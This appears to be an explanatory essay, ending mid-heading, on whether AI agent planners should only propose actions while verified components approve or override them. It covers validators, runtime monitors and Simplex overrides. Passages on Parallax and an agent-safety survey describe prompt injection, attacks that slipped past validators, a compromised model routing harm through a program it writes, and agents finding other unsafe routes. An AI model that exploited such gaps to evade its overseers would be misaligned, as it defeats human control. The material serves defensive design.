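# Should unreliable planners only advise? Granting AI agent components the authority to act by how well their error rates are known

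## Planners, tools and the authority to act

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, manage networks and steer robots. Most agents have a *planner* and *tools*. The planner, usually a language model, chooses which actions to take and in what order. Tools are programs the agent can call to read or change something, such as a database query, a payment function or a motor command. Larger systems add an *orchestrator*, a planner that assigns work to other models or agents.

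People know far more about how some agent components fail than about others. A payment function is ordinary code, often with years of logs. The model that calls it may be a few weeks old, and its input is free text that nobody can list in advance. One proposed design rule is therefore that components with well-known error rates should execute actions, while the others should only advise. The *authority to act* is a component's power to cause an effect in the world without another component's approval.

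### The agent loop

A language model outputs text and nothing else. To give it tools, a developer sends a description of each tool along with the task, and the model can then answer with a structured request, naming a tool and the values to pass to it, instead of ordinary prose. Refunds for lost orders are among the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, and they make a convenient case. In a shop whose agent handles complaints about missing parcels, the exchange might run as follows:

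1. The shop's application sends the model a customer's complaint, with descriptions of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds.
2. The model returns a request to look up order 4417.
3. The application runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added: the parcel left the warehouse three weeks ago and never arrived.
5. The model returns a final reply to the customer or another request, in this case for a refund of $60, and the application goes round again.

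Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same cycle and says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The code for a few tools, such as web search, runs on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, but it is still outside the model.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) leaves the application to decide whether to execute a tool call that the model requests. The paper's formal model of the agent loop includes a controlling function that receives each new message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. The simplest version of this function passes on every call the model requests, but a stricter version that can refuse calls could replace it.

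Commercial products put many controls between a model's request and its execution. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a requested call can go through six steps before it runs, in this order: custom scripts that can block the call, "deny" rules, "ask" rules that require confirmation, the session's permission mode, "allow" rules, and a function the developer has written for calls that are still undecided. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic tells users that instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

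Some systems have no component that decides whether a proposed action may run. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that current agents combine proposal and execution in one step, because the usual frameworks coordinate plans and then treat any output as permitted to run. Fatmi has an interest in this diagnosis, since the paper presents a system meant to fill the gap, but the reasoning is sound. If the application runs every request the model makes, the model has the authority to act, regardless of what the system diagram shows.

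A setting can therefore determine how much authority a model holds. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes an agent might bring about, such as reading stored credentials and deleting files outside its workspace, and worked out the smallest group of participants that could achieve each one. They applied the list to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its two approval modes, the main model could bring about 53% of the outcomes alone. Nearly all the others also needed a reviewer, who was a person in one mode and a second model in the other. In Full Access mode, the main model could bring about all 599 alone. Switching to Full Access added only two outcomes to the 597 the system could already achieve, but it removed the need for anyone else's consent.

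### Four roles

Turning a request into an action involves four jobs. *Proposing* means naming an action, such as refunding $60 on order 4417. *Checking* means comparing the proposal with something else, such as the courier's records or the price the customer paid. *Authorizing* means giving the consent required for the action to happen. *Executing* means carrying out the action, here moving the money. A model that proposes has authority to act only if its proposals can be executed without consent from elsewhere.

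Checking an action and authorizing it are separate functions that are easily confused. A fraud score that appears on a dashboard after the money has gone is a check, but it can't stop the payment. A manager who clicks "approve" on forty refunds without opening any of them is authorizing without checking.

Security engineers also divide authorization itself into decision and enforcement. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes whether to grant access, from a policy enforcement point, which applies that decision when a request arrives. The distinction matters for agents because an access decision is only advice unless something enforces it.

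Real designs combine the roles in different ways. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a design for running wireless networks in which a planner proposes changes and an executor both validates and authorizes them. The executor can commit a change, reject it, pass it to a person or fetch more evidence, and it consults separate verifiers only when it fetches more evidence. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a pattern in which the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. A verifier, which may be a person, another model or a rule-based program, can inspect the plan before an executor carries it out step by step. Approval in this pattern can cover a whole plan, whereas the wireless design requires it for each change.

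### A low error rate and a well-known one

A component's *error rate* is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which it does the wrong thing. The size of the rate is separate from how precisely anyone knows it. Suppose the shop's refund tool has failed 100 times in 10,000 logged calls, and its planner has handled all 20 trial complaints correctly. The planner's observed error rate is lower, at 0% against the tool's 1%, but it is based on only 20 complaints.

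The comparison changes once it allows for chance. An *upper confidence bound* is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a chosen level of confidence. For the refund tool the 95% bound is about 1.2%, barely above the observed rate, because 10,000 calls leave luck little room. For the planner the calculation is short. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A given p stays compatible with the clean record as long as that chance is at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

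upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With n = 20 the exact figure is 13.9%. The planner's true error rate could thus be about 14%, or one complaint in seven. A planner that goes wrong one time in twenty would still get through 20 trials without a mistake more than a third of the time.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this bound for small medical trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. They also used the formula to choose a sample size. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients took the drug with a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, researchers could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment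 is below 31%. Lower error rates take far more trials to establish. At 95% confidence, showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

People who test language models often use a formula based on the central limit theorem instead, but it fails here because it gives an error bar of zero width when a model gets every item right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this on a real tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals, or an approximation called the Wilson interval, over the exact method, whose intervals they find wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for the shop's planner. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every error rate equally likely puts the 95% bound at 13.3%.

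The lower bound is uninformative too. With no failures on record, the exact method sets it at zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports for samples of model output that contain no harmful cases. So the planner could be anywhere from flawless to about fourteen times as error-prone as the tool. If a shop issues 10,000 refunds a month, the tool will fail about 100 times, and the shop can hire someone to handle those failures. But the planner could make between zero and about 1,400 mistakes.

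A *well-characterized component* is one whose error rate its operators know within narrow limits for the conditions of use, whether the rate is high or low. A tool known to fail on 3,000 of every 10,000 calls is well characterized, even though it is unreliable. Logs from quiet months may be a poor guide to the error rate during the holiday rush because of *distribution shift*, meaning any difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and twenty rewordings of one complaint provide much less evidence than twenty separate complaints. Whether any feasible amount of testing can establish how often a planner's rarest failures occur is disputed.

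### The proposed rule

An action is *consequential* if it has an effect worth guarding, such as sending, paying, deleting or moving something. Under the proposed rule, a component may have authority over a consequential action only if its operators know, within narrow limits, its error rate for that action under the conditions of use. Any other component may only propose such actions, and its proposals take effect only if a component that meets this condition consents.

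In this form the rule sets no maximum error rate, so the tool that fails on 30% of its calls would qualify. A workable version needs a limit for each kind of action, and the component's upper confidence bound must fall below it. If the shop set the limit for small refunds at 2%, the refund tool would pass with an upper bound of 1.2%, and the planner would fail with one of 13.9%. The planner would also pass after 149 trials without a mistake, so a planner can in principle qualify with enough evidence.

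That separates it from a stricter position. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) requires that the part of a system that reasons be structurally unable to execute, and that the part that executes be unable to reason. Fokou's reason is security. He assumes that an attacker may already control the model, for instance through *prompt injection*, which is text placed in data an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. A clean test record does not weaken that assumption.

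Some designs do not rely on the planner's error rate for safety. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) includes a theorem that its robot executes no hazardous action, however often the planner fails, provided that its observations are sound. Safety then depends on the sensing error rate, which was measured at 0.72% on the rover. In 5,000 trials with observation error rates of up to 2%, the system took no hazardous action. This design is close to the intent of granting authority by how well error rates are known, because engineers can measure the error rate that its safety depends on.

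The rule also leaves two choices to whoever applies it, and either can reverse the result. One is what counts as a component. Del Rosario and colleagues note that an "executor" may be a plain loop of code, a small language model or a full agent that reasons about every step. A designer who classifies a full agent as an executor gives authority to a second planner whose error rate hasn't been measured. Tools raise a similar problem. A shell runs whatever command it receives, so even a perfect log is no evidence that the commands were wise. OpenCode, another programming agent, has a Plan mode that removes the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves it the shell. Chen and colleagues found that this mode and the normal Build mode could bring about the same 537 outcomes, each without a second participant. It is also hard to separate a planner from its tools. OpenAI advises developers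 to keep the initial set of tools small for accuracy and to test with different numbers of them, which implies that an error rate belongs to a model together with its tools.

The other choice is what counts as an error. If the refund tool sends $60 to the right account for a parcel that did arrive, its log records a success. Error rates kept for each tool therefore miss bad advice that the tools carry out correctly. Errors can also be counted by action or by task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates unsafe single actions from tasks that an agent completes both safely and correctly. In one study it covers, the safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one result on one benchmark, but it shows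 that the same system can look reliable under one reasonable definition of error and unreliable under another.

### Five views

Who should hold the authority to act is an open question for standards bodies as well. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, asked the public how to apply "least privilege", the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires, to an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict. Five views compete:

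- Planners should only advise, and every consequential action should pass through components with well-known error rates.
- An unverified controller may act as it likes, provided that a verified override takes control from it near a safety limit.
- No component should hold standing authority, and each action should need its own authorization, based on what it would do and on the data that led to it.
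- Authority should follow measured reliability, growing as a component's record improves and shrinking when it worsens.
- Capable models should act directly, with few restrictions, because the restrictions cost more than the errors they prevent.

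## The case for planners that only advise

On the strictest view, a planner should never act on its own, however good its record. It may read, reason and propose, but another component must check each proposal and carry it out. Security engineers built software this way long before language models could call tools, and much of the argument for advisory planners comes from them.

### Containing a component that attackers may control

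OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer remotely. Its server needs administrator powers throughout a connection, for instance to use the machine's secret key, and it also processes data from strangers on the internet. A programming error could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. One process handles the network traffic and has no administrator powers. When it needs an operation that requires them, it sends a request to a small process called the monitor, which carries it out only if it is allowed at that stage of the login. The monitor will sign data with the secret key but never hands the key over. If a request is not allowed, the monitor shuts down.

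After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges, and logins were not noticeably slower. Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could take complete control of the network-facing code and worked out what the attacker could do next, so they didn't need to know how often that code went wrong.

In Parallax, Fokou applies this reasoning to AI agents. Many developers protect an agent by writing safety instructions into its prompt. Fokou objects that the model processes those instructions the same way it processes an attacker's text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker who gains control of the model has also defeated the instructions.

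Parallax therefore runs the model in a process that cannot open files or execute commands. This agent process connects only to the model's provider and to a second process, the engine, which holds the tools. At every launch, the agent process tries several things it should be unable to do, such as writing a file, and the system won't start if any of these attempts succeeds.

The engine sends each proposed action through a validator with up to four stages:

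1. Written rules allow or deny the action according to its type and target. A rule might permit reading files in the user's workspace and forbid reading stored credentials.
2. If no rule settles the matter, a pattern matcher looks for known dangerous commands while a small trained classifier looks for signs of an attack. Either one can block the action.
3. A separate language model evaluates doubtful cases, along with any that the rules reserve for it. It sees the proposed action without the conversation behind it, which gives an attacker less text to influence it with.
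4. A person decides whatever remains unresolved. If nobody answers within five minutes, the engine blocks the action.

An error at any stage also blocks the action. The validator uses labels on sensitive data, so it can stop a credential from leaving the machine after several harmless-looking steps.

Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy that the user can restore. This covers only local changes. It couldn't recall an email or recover the $60 if the shop's agent refunded the wrong customer. Fokou recommends that a person approve such irreversible actions.

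The validator treats a proposal to delete a file the same way whether an attacker prompted it, the model is pursuing a badly specified goal, or the model has misunderstood the user. The design therefore guards against ordinary mistakes too.

### Testing the boundary without the model

Fokou began by attacking agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models refused every harmful request, with or without Parallax, so Fokou could not tell from these runs whether the architecture added anything. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied with harmful requests in a brief manual test.

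He then tested the validator without the model. A program sent it 280 harmful tool calls, as a fully compromised planner might, and 50 calls typical of legitimate software work. The harmful calls included disguised commands, chains of individually harmless steps and attempts to tamper with the validator.

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
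| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The configurations differ in how much they use the trained classifier. By default, seven types of action, including sending email and deleting files, skip the classifier, and the language model evaluates them instead. Three attacks got through in this configuration, all of them ambiguous actions that the language model rated harmless. With maximum security, the classifier checks every type of action, and it caused 14 of the 18 false alarms.

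Those false alarms illustrate distribution shift. The classifier had learned to recognize malicious text, and it was 98.8% accurate on new text of that kind. Parallax uses it to recognize malicious actions, a different task from the one its error rate was measured on. In that task, the contents of an ordinary email or file can look like an attack.

The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, 50 legitimate actions without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. The corresponding bound on missed attacks is about 2.7% for the default configuration and 1.1% for maximum security. These bounds assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will encounter, but attackers do not choose their methods at random, and they can keep trying. In the tests, 1.1% of attacks got past the default configuration. If each attempt independently had that chance of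 success, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 65 attempts.

### Distrust based on measured failures

Researchers in automated planning arrived at a similar division of labor because language models were bad at planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed without errors and reached their goal. In one set of tests, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved only one when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to conventional planning software.

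GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. In an experiment on coloring graphs so that no two connected points share a color, letting the model criticize its own answers lowered its score, because it failed to recognize correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using the model to generate candidate plans and external programs, called critics, to test them. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style, and may be language models. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives the criticism and generates another plan. A plan goes to the user or to an executor only after every hard critic has accepted it.

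The appeal of this scheme is that if the hard critics are *sound*, meaning that they never accept an incorrect plan, every plan the system produces is correct, however poor the model is. A weak model only makes the system fail more often to produce a plan. With an external checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, performance rose to 82% on the block puzzles and 70% on a logistics task. On the disguised puzzles it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely suggested anything workable. However, even a sound critic can only guarantee that a plan is correct according to the critic's own description of the world.

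The failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* found that o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, planned better than its predecessors but was still unreliable on harder problems and often produced plans for problems that had no solution. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens any argument that planners should only advise because they plan badly. The guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the model.

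### Cloud servers and physical devices

Two later systems apply the advisory design in settings where a wrong action can be expensive or dangerous. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) apply it to cloud infrastructure, where an agent might shut down a server that a company needs. They identify the model's "direct execution authority" as the central problem. In their design, the model outputs a structured proposal with a justification. A separate control layer checks the proposal against written policies, then checks the justification against current readings. If the model proposes shutting down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the readings show a load of 15%, the control layer rejects the proposal. The model sees placeholder names instead of real server addresses, and each approved action runs on credentials that expire when it finishes.

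He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe. The policies stopped 2,325 of the unsafe requests, and the comparison with readings stopped the other 175. All 7,500 ordinary requests went through. The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

It can be hard to know whether a physical device has carried out an action, because it may acknowledge a command without executing it, or execute it without reporting back. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Huawei, deals with this by defining a contract for each thing a device can do. The contract sets out when the action is permissible, what effect it should have, what evidence would confirm that effect and what may happen after a failure. The planner uses the contracts to make its plan, and a separate program enforces them when the plan runs.

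Suppose a robot has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. If the door swings shut too early and a sensor detects this, the enforcing program lets the robot open it again. But if the robot tries to put the object inside and no sensor reading confirms the result, the program blocks a second attempt, because the first may have worked. The robot may then have to stop with the job unfinished.

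Li and colleagues prove that some choice of this kind is unavoidable when success and failure look identical, repeating a successful action would do harm, and only a repeat can correct a failure. Under those conditions, no controller can guarantee that it will finish the job, avoid a harmful repeat and never report success falsely. The refund shop faces this problem if a payment request times out and nobody can tell whether the money was sent.

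In 17 simulated conditions, ADF-EA completed all 14 tasks that the rules allowed and sent no forbidden commands. Direct execution and the team's own versions of two published methods each sent between 10 and 14 forbidden commands. The simulations do not test how well real sensors would supply the evidence that the contracts require.

These results don't show whether the planner could have followed the rules unaided if it had been told them. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues tested this with teams of robots in *Physical Agentic AI* (2026). They gave a planner, GPT-5.4 mini, the full list of robot skills and rules, then ran it with and without a conventional program that could refuse invalid steps. In a simulated rescue with a drone and a ground robot, invalid commands that reached the robots made up 23% of steps without the program and none with it. To rule out differences in planning, the team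 also ran identical plans both ways on a simulation of a second robot team. Invalid commands went through in 9 of 35 steps without the program and in none with it.

More information also changed the kind of mistake the planner made. One request was to carry a cube to a rooftop helipad, where the robots could not go. A planner without the skill list invented a skill, which is easy to catch. The fully informed planner chose a real destination that nobody had asked for. The enforcing program caught this only because it had a rule comparing destinations with the original request.

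This is the best evidence here that authority matters separately from knowledge, because the plans were the same and only the power to refuse them changed. The experiment was small, with 20 scenarios for each robot team, and the 95% intervals around the two zero rates reach as high as 8% and 10%. Liu and colleagues ran only two trials on physical robots.

### Where the strict view departs from the proposed rule

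Under both the strict view and the proposed rule, an untested planner may propose a consequential action, but another component must approve it. The two differ once the planner has a good record. Under the proposed rule, the shop's planner could eventually qualify to issue small refunds, but under Parallax no number of trials would be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request in Fokou's tests, and he still gives them no authority.

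A defender of the proposed rule could reply that attacks are part of the conditions of use, so operators should measure the planner's error rate under attack. Fokou answers that attackers will invent techniques that current tests don't include. This is a strong reason to distrust a planner's record of good behavior if the planner reads emails or web pages that strangers can write, but a much weaker one if all its inputs come from trusted instruments.

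The other advocates of advisory planners distrust planners for different reasons, which do not match the rule exactly either. Kambhampati and colleagues objected to a high error rate that they knew quite well. GPT-4 failed on 390 of 600 block puzzles, so its error rate on that task is well known, and only an upper limit on the error rate would keep it from acting. Researchers He and Yu emphasize that a model may respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. But a component can be unpredictable on each use and still have a well-known error rate, as the shop's refund tool does.

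The strict view is also less demanding than the rule in one respect, since it does not require knowing the error rate of the component that approves actions. Parallax has a language model among its validators, despite Fokou's principle that the executing side should not reason. That model made the decision in 73 of the 280 blocked attacks he breaks down. It also caused four of the false alarms, and Fokou notes that its verdicts can vary from one run to the next. The proposed rule would not let this model approve anything until its error rate was well known, for the same reason that it requires a well-known error rate from the planner, so Parallax can satisfy the strict view while breaking the rule.

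### Tests by a system's own designers

Parallax, Sovereign Agentic Loops and ADF-EA each test their own system. This is normal for new research and doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a problem that the people who wrote the rules also chose the test cases.

Fokou discloses that his first set of rules missed some attacks, and that he reported the improved results after adding rules for the gaps and 17 new patterns for dangerous commands. He therefore used the same 280 cases to improve the system and to test it, so 98.9% probably overstates how well it would do against new attacks. He has released the cases, so other people can write harder ones.

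In He and Yu's test, every unsafe request either broke a written policy or came with a justification that the readings contradicted. The test included no harmful requests that complied with every policy and came with a truthful justification, though such requests would have passed. The robot experiments likewise included only kinds of faults that the enforcing program had rules for. Such tests can show that a system enforces its rules, but they provide little evidence of how many harmful actions the rules fail to cover.

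Li and colleagues ran one test that avoids part of this problem. They froze their contracts and code before writing six new tasks made up of familiar actions. ADF-EA completed five, while all three comparison methods completed all six. ADF-EA failed to start the remaining task because it wrongly required an action to bring about something that was already true. The failure was harmless, but the team discovered it only because they could no longer adjust the system to the task.

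Fokou claims that a fully compromised planner cannot harm the machine it runs on. No finite set of cases could establish a claim this general, and the three attacks that passed the default configuration count against it. Fokou also acknowledges that the validator examines the command that runs a program but not the program's contents, so a compromised model could write a harmful program and then have the engine run it. If the engine itself is sound, the separation does ensure that the model cannot act without passing the checks. He and Yu prove a similar result for their design, assuming no other route to the servers exists. Neither result shows that an action which passes the checks is safe.

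OpenSSH provides better evidence of this kind. After Provos and colleagues built their version, people discovered new security holes in the program, including one that would have let a stranger take over a machine without logging in. The separation contained them, although its designers had not known about them.

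## The case for letting an unverified controller act under a verified override

In every advisory design, some component must approve a proposal before it takes effect. That is hard to arrange for a car or an aircraft, because its controller issues new commands many times a second and often nobody can say whether a particular steering angle is correct. Many robotics engineers therefore let an unverified controller operate the machine and keep a simpler, verified one ready to take over. An *override* transfers control between them. It checks only whether the verified controller could still bring the machine to safety after a command, not whether the command is correct.

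### Giving commands the benefit of the doubt

This approach owes most to Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) argued that engineers cannot avoid relying on components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine, where the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

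Sha illustrates the solution with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

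Controlling a machine is harder because there may be no such test for a single command. Sha proposes rejecting any command that might make the system unstable and giving every other command "the benefit of doubt". He cites the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex controller for normal use and a backup that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, proven over more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle. Trust in the backup came largely from its control laws' long record, much as the proposed rule would require.

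### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The *baseline controller* is simple and verified, but may do little more than keep the system safe. The *switching logic* is also verified, and decides which of the two is in control.

No baseline controller can rescue a system from every situation. A car one meter from a wall at full speed will hit it whoever is driving. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the *recoverable states* as the largest set with two properties:

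- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the baseline controller acts in any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

Before each step, the switching logic computes the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the system executes the command. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because both the permitted commands and the baseline controller's actions keep it there. This holds whatever the advanced controller does, even if it is broken or under an attacker's control.

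Take a car whose baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can. If the car is moving at speed v, the brakes slow it at a rate a, and it continues at constant speed for a delay t before they act, it needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car covers 2 m during the delay and 10 m while braking. The override must therefore take control by the time an obstacle is 12 m away. At greater distances, the advanced controller may take any action. At 20 m/s, the switching point is 44 m.

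These numbers depend on how hard the car can brake. If the designers can count on only 2.5 m/s², perhaps because the road may be wet, braking takes 20 m and the switching point moves from 12 m to 22 m. On a dry road, that takes control from the advanced controller 10 m earlier than necessary. But if they keep the 12 m switching point and the road is wet, the car will still be moving at about 7 m/s when it reaches the obstacle, because the proof, though valid, assumed stronger braking than the wet road allows.

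Delay can also make a proof fail. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a NASA paper by Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), presents a version of Simplex that a computer can check, in which the monitor inspects the system only at intervals. The designer has to prove three things. The system must start in a safe condition. Between two inspections, it must remain safe whatever the advanced controller does, and if the monitor then calls for a switch, the baseline controller must still be able to rescue it. Once the baseline controller takes over, it must keep the system safe. In the paper's example of a car approaching a wall, the only fact known about the advanced controller was its maximum acceleration. While trying to complete the proof, the team found out how often the monitor had to inspect the car.

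Engineers also want the override to wait as long as it safely can. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that proves a system cannot move from safe states into unsafe ones. On a detailed model of a small power grid, the override took control only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The grid also stayed within its safety limits when the researchers attacked the inputs of the neural network controlling it.

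Whether Simplex satisfies the proposed rule depends on what counts as an error. The rule lets an unmeasured component's proposals take effect if a well-characterized component approves them, and the switching logic approves every command it lets through. But it checks only that the system can still recover. A self-driving car could stay in recoverable states for the whole trip and still take its passenger to the wrong city. This is a problem only if errors other than collisions matter.

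### Checking an escape plan at every step

Verifying the baseline controller is often the hardest part of building a Simplex system. For machines with complicated dynamics, engineers have no general method for constructing a baseline controller that they can prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking specific plans while the system runs. Each step goes as follows:

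1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, writes a sequence of commands that begins with this one and is meant to end somewhere permanently safe.
3. A decision module predicts what the sequence would do.
4. If the whole sequence is safe, it replaces the one in storage. If it is unsafe, or the prediction takes too long, the stored sequence stays.
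5. The system executes the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from storage.

For a car, the sequence might be to make the proposed turn, then pull over and stop. Aircraft can't stop, but they can fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe, however poor either controller is, if it starts with a safe sequence of commands and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. This theorem would also hold for a module that rejected everything, so they prove a second one. It shows that the advanced controller's own command takes effect at every step, without interference, if the advanced controller always leaves a way out, the baseline controller always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

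*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, the team's longer account by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, includes a test with simulated F-16s that fly toward one another from the edge of a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the closest pair were 1,500.5 feet apart.

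A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation where the decision module works from an exact model of the aircraft. Real aircraft would need an allowance for wind and sensor errors. The team made such an allowance in simulations of ground robots, where the module predicted a range of possible positions in about two milliseconds.

At first, one predicted collision sent every robot back to its stored sequence, and no robots in groups of 13 or more reached their destinations. The team also changed this rule so that only as many robots fell back as safety required, and 94% of the robots in groups of 13 then arrived.

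### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, once the baseline controller takes over, it stays in control until a person re-enables the advanced one. The system is safe but may never finish its job. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control, and retrained the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller was running.

They tested this on a simulated rover that needs 0.2 m to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. The designers added a safety distance of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for gaps between its sensors, so the override acts if the next command would bring the rover closer than 0.41 m to an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, and it prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

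While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not executed. A simulation predicts each command's effect, and the training process heavily penalizes those that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The override took control in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, before and after the retraining. After retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller with other layouts.

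An override can also keep a controller from learning from its mistakes. In a separate pendulum-balancing experiment, the team trained some networks with an override that replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the networks learned only from the replacement. Tested without the override, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks that had been penalized for such commands in training gave none.

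Operators can measure a planner by counting how often the override takes control. Each time, the override records a dangerous command that did no damage. This happened in 4.6% of the rover's runs. The count covers only the kinds of error that the override can detect.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* changes a command only as much as is needed to satisfy a safety condition, which is less drastic than taking control away entirely when a command is slightly too fast. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h(x), where x is the state of the system. Designers choose h so that it is zero or more in every state they consider safe and negative in the others. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance left before a line it must not cross.

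The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

Here γ is a positive number called the gain. When h is large, the robot may approach the line quickly. The permitted speed shrinks with h, and once h reaches zero, h may not fall any further. A robot that starts on the safe side and always satisfies this condition will therefore stay on that side.

Usually many commands satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposed command by minimizing the squared difference between them. For many robots, this is a standard optimization problem that a small computer can solve at every step.

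Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the line, the gain is 2 per second, and the controller requests an approach speed of 1.5 m/s. Since h falls at the approach speed, the condition allows at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. The filter cuts the request to 1.0 m/s, but it would have left a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged. The limit shrinks in proportion to the distance, reaching 0.5 m/s at 0.25 m, so the robot gets ever closer to the line but never crosses it.

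This calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 meter to stop from 1.0 m/s, twice the distance it has. A sound barrier function for such a robot has to include the braking distance, for instance by subtracting v²/(2a) from the distance to the line. As in Simplex, the designers then have to ask how accurately they know what the brakes can do.

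Sheikhi and colleagues also note that barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated systems, and that at some step the optimization may have no solution, which leaves the filter without a safe command to issue. Their own design then falls back on its stored sequence. Phan and colleagues add that a filter which estimates the effects of commands from data has no formal guarantee. A filter that measures distance with a camera and a neural network also depends on that network's error rate.

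### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

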